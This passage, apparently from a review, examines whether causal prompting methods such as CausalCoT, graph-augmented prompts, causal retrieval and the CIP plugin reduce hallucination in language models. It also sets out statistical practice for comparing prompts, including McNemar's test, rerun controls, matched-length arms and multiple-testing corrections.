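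A stricter method began the model's reply with "The answer is", which forced it to answer immediately. Average accuracy on the mathematics problems then fell from 83.8% to 32.8% for the four models tested this way. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions also fell, by 9 points, although the plain instruction had barely affected it. The awkward format may therefore have caused some of the loss in mathematics, but a fall of 51 points is too large for it to be the only cause.

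### Using a supplied document

When the prompt includes a document, reasoning could help a model find the relevant passage or lead it to add things the document doesn't support. Step-by-step prompting made little difference when Cheng and colleagues had models summarise news articles and compared the results with reference summaries. Llama-3.1-8B's score for similarity of meaning went from 91.8% to 91.1% with the prompt, and the score of a reasoning model based on Llama went from 91.3% to 92.4%. This is a weak test of faithfulness, because a summary can resemble the reference and still contain an invented detail.

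Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) set up a stricter test in *HalluWorld*. They described small simulated worlds to models and asked questions whose answers a program could check. Some questions were about what was in the scene, and others were about what would happen after a fire, a flood or a step on a pressure plate. The table gives the percentage of false answers without and with reasoning.

| Model | What is in the scene | What would happen | All questions |
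|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7 → 1.7 | 20.1 → 25.2 | 5.9 → 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 → 1.1 | 19.7 → 24.0 | 7.2 → 7.7 |

Reasoning roughly halved the misreadings but made both models worse at working out effects. This is a problem for the causal proposal, which should help most with questions about effects. One possible reason is that the harder levels included notice boards that contradicted what the model had already observed. Liu and colleagues found that models tended to rely on such notices over their own observations, and longer reasoning may give a model more chances to do so.

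### When models reason unasked

All these comparisons rely on the assumption that a model reasons only when asked, which is often false. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out some reasoning in 99.9% of its answers to the mathematics problems that Lei and colleagues gave it, so a direct prompt was effectively a step-by-step prompt.

When a model often reasons without being asked, comparing prompts understates the benefit of reasoning. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right when it answers immediately and 80% when it reasons, and that it reasons unasked 90% of the time. Its accuracy with a direct prompt is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. A step-by-step prompt raises this to 80%, so the measured gain is 4 points, although reasoning itself raises accuracy by 40 points.

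The format of a question also changes how often a model reasons. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in two other formats. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reasoned visibly in 87% of its answers to the original questions, 90% when it had to produce the number itself, and 37% when it was asked whether a proposed answer was correct. The same prompt to reason could therefore show a larger benefit on yes-or-no questions simply because fewer of those answers included reasoning without it.

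Conversely, GPT-5.4 usually gave only the answer to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, even when told to think step by step. (The study covers only the text that a model shows, so GPT-5.4 may have computed intermediate results without writing them.) Anyone comparing prompts should therefore record how many answers contain reasoning under each one. For causal prompts, they should also record how many answers discuss causes, because a causal prompt can change less if the model already discusses causes when given a direct prompt.

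### Kinds of causal prompt

Causal prompts differ mainly in what they add to the question:

| Kind | What the model receives besides the question | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | a sentence telling it to consider causes | reasoning in any form, then an answer |
| CausalCoT | six steps to follow | a graph, a formula, a calculation and an answer |
| Extracted graph | a graph that it drew from the text earlier | an answer based on its own graph |
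| Supplied graph | a graph that another model drew | an answer based on that graph |
| Causal retrieval | passages or facts linked to the question by cause and effect | an answer based on what it received |
| Front-door prompting | worked examples matched to its earlier lines of reasoning | several answers, which a program combines |

A bare instruction might be "Consider what caused what before you answer". When a model is asked why the bridge over the reservoir's valley was closed, this could lead it to look for a stated reason and find the repainting. The instruction adds no facts and no method, so any benefit has to come from the model making better use of what it already has.

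The instruction also assumes that there is a cause to find. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on terms and entities that don't exist, suggests why this might be risky. Reasoning models were more likely than others to decline when asked whether the thing existed, but they failed substantially more often when asked for its meaning, or for a date or place. Asking for a cause could have a similar effect when the source gives none. In an extreme case, Zhao and Yan's small model called every pair of events causal under the Dr.ECI prompts.

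### From graph to calculation

CausalCoT, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the model a method to follow. It suits questions like this one, which comes with all the numbers:

> Heavy rain falls on half of all days, and light rain on the rest. Heavy rain makes floods more likely and makes crews more likely to raise a flood barrier. They raise it on 80% of days with heavy rain and 20% of days with light rain. In heavy rain, the road floods on 60% of days with the barrier up and 70% with it down. In light rain, the figures are 10% and 20%. Does raising the barrier make a flood less likely?

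The six steps would produce something like this:

1. Draw the graph: rain → barrier, rain → flood, barrier → flood.
2. Identify the type of question: the average effect of an intervention.
3. Write the question in symbols: P(flood | do(barrier up)) − P(flood | do(barrier down)), where "do" marks an intervention.
4. Collect the numbers from the text.
5. Find a formula that uses only those numbers. Because rain affects both the barrier and floods, compare days with the same rain and then average over the two kinds of day.
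6. Calculate: 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.7) + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.1.

The barrier lowers the chance of a flood by ten percentage points, so the answer is yes. A model that relied on the raw correlation would have answered no, because the road floods on 50% of days with the barrier up and only 30% of days with it down. That difference arises because crews mostly raise the barrier in heavy rain. The causal proposal is meant to prevent this kind of error.

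The model makes the same error again if it reverses a single arrow in step 1, drawing barrier → rain instead of rain → barrier. In this graph, the barrier affects the road partly through rain, so the correct formula in step 5 is the raw difference, 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. Every later step is valid, so the model has a formal derivation of a false answer. The graph is still acyclic, so its causal consistency score (CCS) is 1. A person reading the graph could easily spot the mistake, but none of the six steps makes the model go back and check it.

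### Graphs that a model extracts or receives

In *NoisyCausal* (Xu and Fu, 2026), the model lists the relevant variables and builds a graph from the text before it answers. The method then rewrites the question as a structured prompt based on that graph. For the reservoir source, the prompt would include an arrow from repainting to the closed bridge but none from the flood to the bridge. This could stop the model from linking the flood to the closure just because they appear close together.

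They tested the method on scenarios generated from known causal graphs and modified with irrelevant details, altered values, hidden common causes and missing information. They report that it significantly outperformed standard prompts and also worked, without further adjustment, on CLADDER, an existing benchmark of causal questions. Because every scenario came from a known graph, there was always a correct graph for the model to find, which is not guaranteed with ordinary text.

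If the extraction goes wrong, the second prompt includes the model's mistake as part of the question. Missing variables do as much damage as wrong arrows. A graph of the flood barrier that left out the rain would lead to the raw difference and the wrong answer. *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) argues more generally that logically valid reasoning can reach incorrect conclusions when it omits a critical variable. In their survey of causal reasoning methods, Li and colleagues note that complete graphs of real situations are very hard to build and that small changes to a prompt can change the causal relations a model outputs.

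A second model can draw the graph instead, as in CIP. It may extract relations better if trained for it, and the answering model then doesn't have to do both extraction and answering. However, the answering model may copy the arrows it receives without checking them against the source. A supplied graph also summarises the source, so a fair baseline would give the model the same relations in ordinary sentences. If the sentences worked equally well, the benefit would come from the information rather than the graph format.

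Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Structured Reasoning*, report very large gains from a related method, which adds code and facts from a knowledge graph to the prompt. Their results are hard to trust. On one dataset, they report that the correct answer was the model's top choice for 99.3% of questions but among its top five for only 95.3%. This is impossible under their own definition, because the top choice is always among the top five.

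### Retrieval along causal links

Ordinary retrieval looks for passages that resemble the question. If the question is why the valley road flooded, it would easily find the sentence about the spillway and the road, but it might miss the one about heavy rain, which mentions neither the road nor the flood. Causal retrieval follows the arrows in a causal graph backwards from the flooded road to the spillway, the reservoir and the rain. CausalRAG (2025) builds such a graph from the documents and uses it in this way to select passages for the model. CDF-RAG, from the same year, also rewrites the question as it searches and checks the answer against the causal paths it has found.

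These methods can also supply facts that the model never learned, but an error in the graph could determine what evidence the model sees. If the graph wrongly links the flood to the bridge, a question about the bridge could retrieve three accurate sentences about the flood and none about the repainting. The prompt would then contain nothing that contradicts the false explanation.

A simpler way to add causal knowledge has had modest results. *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?* (Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, 2025) describes an earlier method, CARE-CA, which adds related causal concepts from a knowledge graph to the prompt. CARE-CA's developers reported that accuracy on CLADDER rose from 60.0% to 63.0% with T5, a much older language model.

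### Sampling over lines of reasoning

Front-door prompting borrows a technique for estimating a causal effect when a hidden factor influences both the cause and the outcome. The technique works if the cause affects the outcome only through some visible intermediate step, and if the hidden factor does not affect that step directly. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering*, apply it to stereotyped answers. The cause is the question Q, the intermediate step is the reasoning c that the model writes, and the outcome is the answer A. The hidden factor is whatever social associations the model picked up in pretraining. The formula is:

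P(A | do(Q)) = Σ_c P(c | Q) × Σ_q P(A | c, q) P(q)

The first part is how often the model follows each line of reasoning. The second is how likely each answer is given that reasoning, averaged over questions q. Nobody can run the model on every possible question, so the method approximates the second part with a few worked examples.

In their example, store security staff are talking to a Jewish receptionist and a Black receptionist, and the question is which receptionist stole merchandise. The method samples many lines of reasoning and groups similar ones. In one group, the reasoning is that there is no evidence against either person, while in two others it relies on racist stereotypes. For each group, the method finds worked examples with similar flaws, puts the flawed reasoning and a corrected version in the prompt, and asks the question again. It then weights the new answers by group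 size.

The same procedure could, in principle, correct a false causal claim. Suppose four of ten lines of reasoning correctly give repainting as the reason for the bridge's closure and six wrongly give the flood. A majority vote would choose the flood. Suppose also that, after the worked examples, the model answers "the flood" 10% of the time when it starts from the repainting and 50% of the time when it starts from the flood. The weighted total for the flood is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34, which is less than half, so the final answer is the repainting. If the examples had made no difference, the final answer would have been the flood.

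It is doubtful whether language models meet the technique's conditions. The hidden factor must not affect the reasoning, but in the receptionist example the stereotypes appear in the reasoning. The question must also affect the answer only through the reasoning, but Yao and colleagues found reasoning models whose final answers did not match the reasoning they had just produced. The technique's results may therefore depend more on the worked examples than on the causal formula.

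Yang and colleagues report fairer answers on two social bias benchmarks with no loss of accuracy, but they did not test for factual errors in general. Any such test should include majority voting as a baseline. When Zhao and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers, GPT-5 mini's rate of false answers fell by 8 points. About three-quarters of the drop on SimpleQA came from more declined questions, and the rest came from more correct answers.

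### Results on CLADDER

CLADDER consists of yes-or-no questions similar to the one about the flood barrier. Jin and colleagues, who created it, reported that CausalCoT raised GPT-4's accuracy from 62.0% to 70.4%. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the comparison with the newer GPT-4o and added several other prompts. They used 1,000 ordinary questions and two altered versions of each. One version replaced the effect with something unrelated, such as ice cream sales in a question about smoking, and the other replaced both cause and effect with meaningless words. The first column of percentages covers all 3,000 questions, and the others cover only the ordinary ones.

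| Prompt | All questions | Associations | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 82.0 | 95.1 | 90.9 | 70.1 |
| Step-by-step | 83.2 | 95.6 | 92.9 | 71.1 |
| CausalCoT | 79.6 | 93.1 | 88.3 | 65.3 |
| CausalCoT, majority of ten | 82.0 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 69.6 |
| Causal tree of thoughts | 86.4 | 96.3 | 91.9 | 76.4 |
| Causal program of thoughts | 90.8 | 91.6 | 94.4 | 92.5 |

CausalCoT did worse than both baselines on every type of question. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o already did much of what the six steps require. When Shrestha and colleagues examined 100 of its wrong answers to the direct prompt, only 23 relied on intuition instead of calculation. In another 42 it got the causal relations in the question wrong, in 27 it used the wrong formula, and in 8 it copied the wrong numbers. CausalCoT has steps for drawing the graph and finding the formula, but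 prompting a model to do these steps doesn't ensure that it does them correctly. The step-by-step prompt beat the direct one by only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

The two new methods did better. The causal tree of thoughts follows the same six steps but generates three alternatives at the steps where errors are common, including the graph. The model scores each alternative from 1 to 10 and continues with the best. It can therefore reject a wrong arrow before building on it, but the method requires many more calls to the model.

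In the causal program of thoughts, the model writes code for DoWhy, a software library for causal inference. The computer runs the code, and the model uses the estimated effect to answer. Accuracy rose most on counterfactuals, from 70.1% to 92.5%. The software does the calculation, but the model still has to specify the problem correctly. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of using the software, because the prompt included three worked examples and a warning against confusing two kinds of probability, a mistake the researchers had often seen in their experiments.

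Models trained to reason did nearly as well without any causal prompt. With a direct prompt, o3-mini scored 86.8% and DeepSeek-R1 88.1%, both higher than GPT-4o with the causal tree of thoughts. General reasoning seems to provide much of the benefit on these questions, with a further gain from passing the calculation to specialised software.

The CLADDER results are weaker evidence about hallucination than they might seem. The questions supply the causal relations and probabilities, and the correct answer follows from them even when they are absurd. A model that does well is good at calculating from a description, which is a form of faithfulness to a source, but it may still invent causes when it has to rely on its own knowledge. Every question requires a yes or no, so a wrong answer counts as one error regardless of how many false causal claims led to it.

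## Measuring the effect of a prompt across models

A prompt's effect on a model is the model's error rate under the direct prompt minus its error rate under the new prompt, on the same questions. Suppose a model answers 800 factual questions under a direct prompt and again under a causal prompt, and an error is a false answer:

| | Causal prompt: right | Causal prompt: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
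| Direct prompt: right | 600 | 40 | 640 |
| Direct prompt: wrong | 72 | 88 | 160 |
| Total | 672 | 128 | 800 |

The error rate falls from 20% to 16%, so the effect is 4 percentage points. In the terms of *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), the causal prompt makes 72 fixes and 40 breaks, and only the difference between them counts:

effect = (fixes − breaks) / questions = 32/800 = 4 points

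prevented fraction = (fixes − breaks) / errors under the direct prompt = 32/160 = 20%

The prevented fraction resembles the epidemiologists' calculation for the contaminated well, applied to something that reduces harm. It is a net figure that subtracts the 40 new errors from the 72 that the causal prompt corrected. The prompt corrected 45% of the 160 original errors, but that percentage leaves out the new ones.

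The share of errors prevented also needs to be reported with the effect in percentage points. A 4-point drop in the error rate prevents 20% of the errors in a model that starts with a 20% error rate, and 80% in one that starts at 5%.

### Testing for chance

McNemar's test uses only the 112 questions on which the two prompts gave different results. If the prompts were equally good, each of these would be as likely to be a break as a fix, so there should be about 56 of each. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which applies the test to 164 programming problems under different prompts, gives the formula:

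statistic = (fixes − breaks)² / (fixes + breaks) = 1024/112 = 9.1

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value above 9.1 about 0.25% of the time. The causal prompt therefore probably reduced errors on questions like these.

The size of the reduction is less certain. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 6.6 points for the effect, and from about 8% to 31% for the prevented fraction. Both intervals are calculated by pairing answers to the same question, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for comparing prompts as well as models. The same questions tend to be hard under both prompts, and pairing removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would widen the interval for the effect to between 0.2 and 7.8 points.

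### Running the direct prompt again

Some of the 112 changes would have happened without any causal prompt, because answers vary from run to run. To find out how many, evaluators can run the direct prompt a second time. The result might look like this:

| Compared with the first direct run | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Results changed | Net reduction | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
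| Causal prompt | 72 | 40 | 112 | 32 | 9.1 |
| Direct prompt again | 45 | 43 | 88 | 2 | 0.05 |

Repeating the direct prompt changes the result on 88 questions, so many of the changes between the two prompts are noise, and causal reasoning does not account for all 72 fixes. Random changes go in both directions about equally often, so they do not explain the net reduction of 32.

The rerun matters even more when researchers test a prompt only on questions a model has already got wrong. In this example, they would see the causal prompt correct 45% of the failures and introduce no errors, since every question started out wrong. Asking the same questions again would have corrected 28%.

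*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) measured this kind of noise in a system that searches documents before answering. The prompt stayed the same while the collection of documents grew. On 400 questions, answers from the small and large collections differed in meaning in 21.1% of comparisons. Answers from the same collection differed in 10.9%, so about 10 points are attributable to the larger collection. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because most gains and losses cancelled out.

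The same subtraction works for prompts if evaluators ask each question at least twice under each one:

excess turnover = disagreement between prompts − average disagreement between reruns of the same prompt

In the 800-question example, this is 14% − 11% = 3 points, assuming the causal prompt's results vary as much between runs as the direct prompt's. It measures how much the prompt changes results, for better or worse.

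More runs also make small effects easier to detect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons, randomness in the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many answers.

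Temperature controls how freely a model samples words. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove the randomness, because this changes the behaviour under study. In one of Miller's constructed examples, doing so raises a model's average score from 67% to 75% without any change in the model's knowledge.

### Arms that isolate the causal ingredient

Even a significant effect may come from the prompt's length, its request for reasoning or the information it contains, rather than from its instruction to reason causally. Adding comparison arms to the experiment can separate these explanations.

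| Arm | What the model receives | Where the gain probably came from if this arm does as well |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, run again | the question, as before | chance |
| Step-by-step prompt of equal length | a request to reason that doesn't mention causes | reasoning in general, or a longer prompt |
| Shuffled graph | the same events, with the arrows rearranged | the list of events, or the format |
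| Non-causal facts | an equally long list of facts from the source | extra information or emphasis |
| Retrieval without a graph | the same documents | the documents |

For the reservoir source, the shuffled graph might have an arrow from heavy rain to the closed bridge and another from repainting to the flooded road. The list of non-causal facts could include that the reservoir has a spillway and that a road runs through the valley. The arm with this list is especially important for a method like CIP, in which a second model reads the source and passes on what it found.

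Length is the easiest feature of a prompt to control for. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether models do better when the whole prompt appears twice. In a separate arm, they padded the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated version. The padding did not help, so length alone does not explain the improvement from repetition.

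Full stops are an unrealistic substitute for instructions, though. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) instead uses several paraphrases of a wordier version of its simple prompt, none of which mention the strategies being tested. This is probably the best design to follow for a step-by-step arm.

In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) gave models a data analysis guide written by another model, an irrelevant guide to setting up office supplies that was within 1% of the same length, or no guide. The models passed 67.5% of tasks with the relevant guide, 66.9% with the office guide and 68.3% with no guide. Without the no-guide condition, the relevant guide would have looked slightly helpful. Huang notes that the office guide may not be harmless, since irrelevant instructions can change how a model behaves.

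A shuffled graph has the same problem in a worse form, because it is misleading. Xu and Fu ran this arm on their generated scenarios:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct graph | 80.7% |
| Correct graph, as a bare list of arrows | 74.3% |
| No graph | 65.3% |
| Randomly rewired graph | 60.9% |

The correct graph beat the rewired one by almost 20 points, but about 4 of those points reflect harm from the rewired graph. Comparing the correct graph with no graph gives a better estimate of its benefit, about 15 points. In further tests, reversing arrows did more harm than deleting them or adding false ones.

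This is good evidence that the direction of the arrows matters, not just the format. But the conditions were favourable, because the correct answers in this dataset follow from the graph.

*Form, Not Content?* (2026) applies a similar method to computer code. The prompt describes an error in the model's program, and the control prompt keeps the same layout but gives a false description. Li and colleagues used a comparable control for training, with causal questions and answers but no graphs.

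An experiment with several arms can split a gain into parts. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) examines systems in which a second model revises a first model's answer. In one pair of models, accuracy on difficult science questions rose from 61.6% to 79.3%. Solving the question afresh added 14.6 points, the format of the revision prompt subtracted 1.5, and the content of the first answer added 4.5. The 4.5 points came from 16 answers corrected and 7 made wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another pair, the first answer's content lowered accuracy by 3 points, although the whole system gained 54. A causal prompt could likewise produce a large gain even if the causes contributed little or nothing to it.

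### What to hold equal or report

Some differences between prompts show up only in the answers, and evaluators cannot always prevent them. Where they can't, they should report them.

In the 800-question example, suppose the model declined to answer 50 of the 72 fixed questions under the causal prompt. False answers would still fall from 160 to 128, and the prevented fraction would still be 20%. But correct answers would fall from 640 to 622, and readers could see this only if evaluators reported declined answers separately.

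When answers differ in length, the rate of false statements per claim can hide a rise in their number, as with the biographies by Alpaca and Vicuna. If a direct prompt produces five claims, one of them false, and a causal prompt produces twelve, two of them false, the rate falls from 20% to 17% while the number of false claims doubles. Evaluators should report both the rate and the number.

Almost any rewording of a prompt changes some results. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o difficult science questions 100 times each, starting with either "Please answer" or "I order you to answer". Accuracy on single questions differed by up to 60 percentage points, in either direction, but the differences balanced out over the whole set. A few examples of a causal prompt correcting an error therefore prove very little, since a change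 in politeness can produce them too.

A single causal prompt also tests only one wording of the idea. A fair test uses several wordings of each kind of prompt and checks whether results differ more between kinds than within them. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) ran a simpler check on thermodynamics problems, using 17 prompts three times each. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, while random variation in a three-run average was about 3 points, so some prompts clearly did better than others. However, a prompt that told the model to analyse the problem before answering brought no significant gain.

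Part of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and found that rigid answer matching often rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. Results varied much less between templates when a language model judged the answers. Rigid matching could also lower a model's score under a causal prompt if the prompt led the model to put a correct answer inside a long explanation.

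**Judging.** A judge who knows which answers came from the causal prompt may rate them more leniently. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people rated a shuffled mix of answers from different arms without knowing which arm each came from. Ning and Li also gave their automated judge anonymous answers, and loaded the correct answers only after the judging was complete.

Causal answers are harder to disguise because they contain arrows and phrases such as "this led to". Evaluators can give the judge only the final answers, or rewrite all claims in one format. The judge's instructions should also be the same for every arm. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how rephrasing those instructions affects automated judges. Evaluators could repeat the judging with a second version of the instructions.

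### How many questions?

A small test can miss a real effect. For a one-run comparison of two prompts, the formula that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses for paired tests becomes:

questions needed = 7.85 × (share of results that change − effect²) / effect²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. In the worked example, 14% of results change and the effect is 0.04, so about 680 questions are enough. Detecting an effect half as large would take about 2,700 questions if the same share of results changed. Miller's example, which uses different assumptions, gives 969 questions for a difference of 3 points.

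Many published comparisons fall short of this standard. Kotawala checked 40 pairs of models on one public leaderboard and found that the test sets were too small to support 11 of the reported differences. For one pair, a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions was significant at the 0.05 level under one version of McNemar's test (p = 0.049) but not under another (p = 0.054).

Questions also have to be independent for these numbers to hold. Miller found that uncertainty on DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, was three times larger once the calculation allowed for the shared passages. The same applies when evaluators count several claims from one answer or several wordings of one question separately, or treat ten models' answers to the same 800 questions as 8,000 independent tests.

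### Several models, many tests

If a prompt has no effect and is tested on ten models, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.5% here. The worked example, with a p-value of 0.25%, would still be significant.

Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on until one fails. If three models had p-values of 0.25%, 2% and 4%, only the first would pass Bonferroni, whose threshold is 1.7% for every test. Holm's thresholds are 1.7%, 2.5% and 5%, so all three would pass. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* uses Holm's method for its seven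 main comparisons.

The number of significant results can still be informative without a correction if researchers report all their results. Leviathan and colleagues made 70 comparisons across seven models at a lenient threshold of 10%. Chance would produce about seven significant results, roughly half of them losses, but they found 47 wins and no losses. The evidence is much weaker when they also asked the models to think step by step. They found 5 wins and 1 loss in 28 comparisons, where chance would produce about three significant results.

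A significant effect in one model and not in another doesn't prove that the prompt works better in the first. Suppose the effects are 4 and 2 points, each with a standard error of 1.3. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 2 points with a standard error of about 1.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

To find out how much the effect really varies, evaluators can compare the spread between models with the spread that sampling error would produce:

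real variance between models ≈ observed variance of the effects − average squared standard error

Suppose the average effect over ten models is 4 points. If the effects have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the models may all respond to the prompt in the same way. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the true effects vary between models with a standard deviation of about 4.8, and the effect on a new model could plausibly lie between −5 and 13. Testing more questions would not narrow that range, because it comes from differences between the models.

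Huang used a statistical model that accounts for task difficulty and model strength, then checked it with McNemar's test. Across nine model configurations and 56 tasks, one version of the guide helped in 20 combinations of task and model and hurt in 19. The average effect was close to zero, even though 39 results differed with the guide. Huang ran everything three times and used the majority result, which removes some but not all of the noise.

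### Harm behind an average gain

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared a step-by-step prompt with a direct one on eight models. Each model answered 198 difficult science questions 25 times under each prompt. The step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and by 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, though the latter gain was not statistically significant. Among models with built-in reasoning, o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini gained 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. The average across those three is a gain of 0.9 points, which hides the loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

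Averages can also hide harm within a single model. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average accuracy rose with the step-by-step prompt, but the share of questions it answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 points. A question that drops from 25 correct answers to 23 barely lowers the average, and large gains on hard questions can outweigh many such losses. Occasional new errors may matter more than better accuracy on hard questions to someone who relies on the model for routine ones.

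A study of causal prompts should report the effect for each model, listing separately the wrong answers that the prompt corrected and the right answers that it made wrong. It should also report any group of questions on which errors increased, such as questions about events with no stated cause.

### Medical screening: the arm that decided it

Ngo and Rahgozar (2026), in *Causal-Enhanced AI Agents for Medical Research Screening*, show how much one extra arm can change a conclusion. They built an agent that answers questions about 234 abstracts on exercise and dementia. It retrieves evidence through LightRAG, an existing retrieval system, then reasons about causal pathways and draws them as a graph. They compared it with GPT-5-mini without access to the abstracts, and with LightRAG alone:

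| System | Score out of 100 | Answers with a hallucination | Typical length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no documents | 34 | 1 of 10 | 250–400 |
| LightRAG alone | 94 | 0 of 10 | 600–900 |
| Causal agent | 95 | 0 of 10 | 1,600–1,800 |

In the paper's abstract, the causal agent scores 95% and the baseline 34%. Most of that gap arises because the baseline had no documents. One question was "What was the sample size in the 36-week study?", which nobody could answer without knowing which study it meant. The baseline scored zero on five of the ten questions. LightRAG alone closed 60 of the 61 points, so on these figures causal reasoning can account for at most one point. The answers also became two to three times longer.

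LightRAG is imperfect as the arm without a graph because it builds its own graph of entities and relationships from the abstracts, and some of those relationships are causal. The comparison therefore tests the agent's added causal reasoning and diagrams, but it does not show whether causal links help with retrieval.

Ngo and Rahgozar asked ten questions, once each, which is too few to support their conclusion that grounding answers in evidence eliminates hallucinations, as they suggest in their list of limitations. The usual formula for a standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives exactly zero when the observed rate p is zero, however small the number of questions n. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn about this failure in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and recommend other intervals for small tests.

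Zero hallucinations in ten answers is compatible with a true rate of more than one in four. A system that hallucinated in a share r of its answers would answer ten questions without a hallucination with probability (1 − r)¹⁰, which is about 5% at r = 26% and about 2.5% at r = 31%. These two values of r are the upper limits of the exact one-sided and two-sided 95% intervals. The Wilson interval, one of those that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, has an upper limit of 28%. Lowering the one-sided limit to 1% would take about 300 answers without a hallucination.

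The difference between one hallucination and none is also not significant, since it rests on a single answer. LightRAG alone had none, so the causal agent could not have had fewer. A test of whether the causal step reduces hallucination needs questions on which plain retrieval still makes errors.

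## The CIP experiment: its theory, scores and reported gains

Ma and colleagues tested CIP with a fairer comparison than the medical screening study, whose baseline had no documents to answer from. Both of their prompts contain the full source document, and the causal prompt adds a graph of the relations in it. They report gains on all seven models they tested. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication, a revised version of the paper, or the comparison with human judgements promised in its conclusion. The case for CIP therefore depends on the original paper, in which several numbers are inconsistent with each other.

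### From document to prompt

The Causal Inference Plugin (CIP) is a language model with 7 billion parameters that reads the document before the main model does. For each relation it finds, it outputs two entities, an arrow between them, a strength from 0 to 1 and a type. The causal prompt lists this output under the heading "Causal Structure", followed by the full document. The main model does not change, so the same plugin can work with any model.

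Only one of the three types of relation is causal. "Heavy rainfall causes flooding" is a causal relation, "Alice is a doctor" is an attribute, and "J.K. Rowling wrote Harry Potter" is a factual relation. The "causal structure" in a prompt can therefore include ordinary facts from the document. A plain list of those facts might help just as much, but the experiment doesn't include that comparison.

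To train the plugin, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o extract relations from documents and taught the smaller model to imitate the results. They filtered the examples by automatic scores, and people reviewed a sample of 3,000.

CIP can also search the web. It picks out relations that the document does not cover and runs all the searches at once before the main model starts writing. Ma and colleagues report that GPT-4o responded in 3.83 seconds with this method, compared with 6.92 seconds when searching one step at a time.

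### Seven models, 800 questions

The benchmark has 800 samples. Two hundred come from *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 35,000 samples built to test whether models recognise hallucinations. Another 300 come from CausalBench, a set of causal reasoning questions, and 300 from CLADDER.

A program scored the answers without human annotators. It extracted a knowledge graph from the source documents and split each answer into claims. A claim counted as supported if the graph contained a path matching the claim's entities and relation. The main table reports the number of supported claims per answer (AC) and the share of answers without causal loops (CCS).

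| Model | AC, direct | AC, causal | CCS, direct | CCS, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 2.96 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.48 | 4.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.92 | 4.25 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.47 | 1.16 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-32B-Preview | 0.35 | 1.50 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.80 | 2.10 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

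All 14 comparisons favour the causal prompt. If the prompt had no effect and the results were independent across models, all seven models would improve on a given score less than 1% of the time.

For GPT-4o, Ma and colleagues also tested a step-by-step prompt and a retrieval prompt, which supplies the five passages most similar to the question. The step-by-step prompt scored 0.42 on supported claims and 0.08 on CCS, and the retrieval prompt scored 0.51 and 0.12. CIP scored far higher than both. These comparisons are better evidence than a comparison with the direct prompt alone, because they suggest that asking for reasoning in general does not produce the gain.

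According to the appendix, the table reports AC "to highlight absolute gains". A good reason to do so is that the attributable rate (AR) does not measure how much an answer tells the user. GPT-4o averaged almost three supported facts per answer with CIP and about one for every three answers without it.

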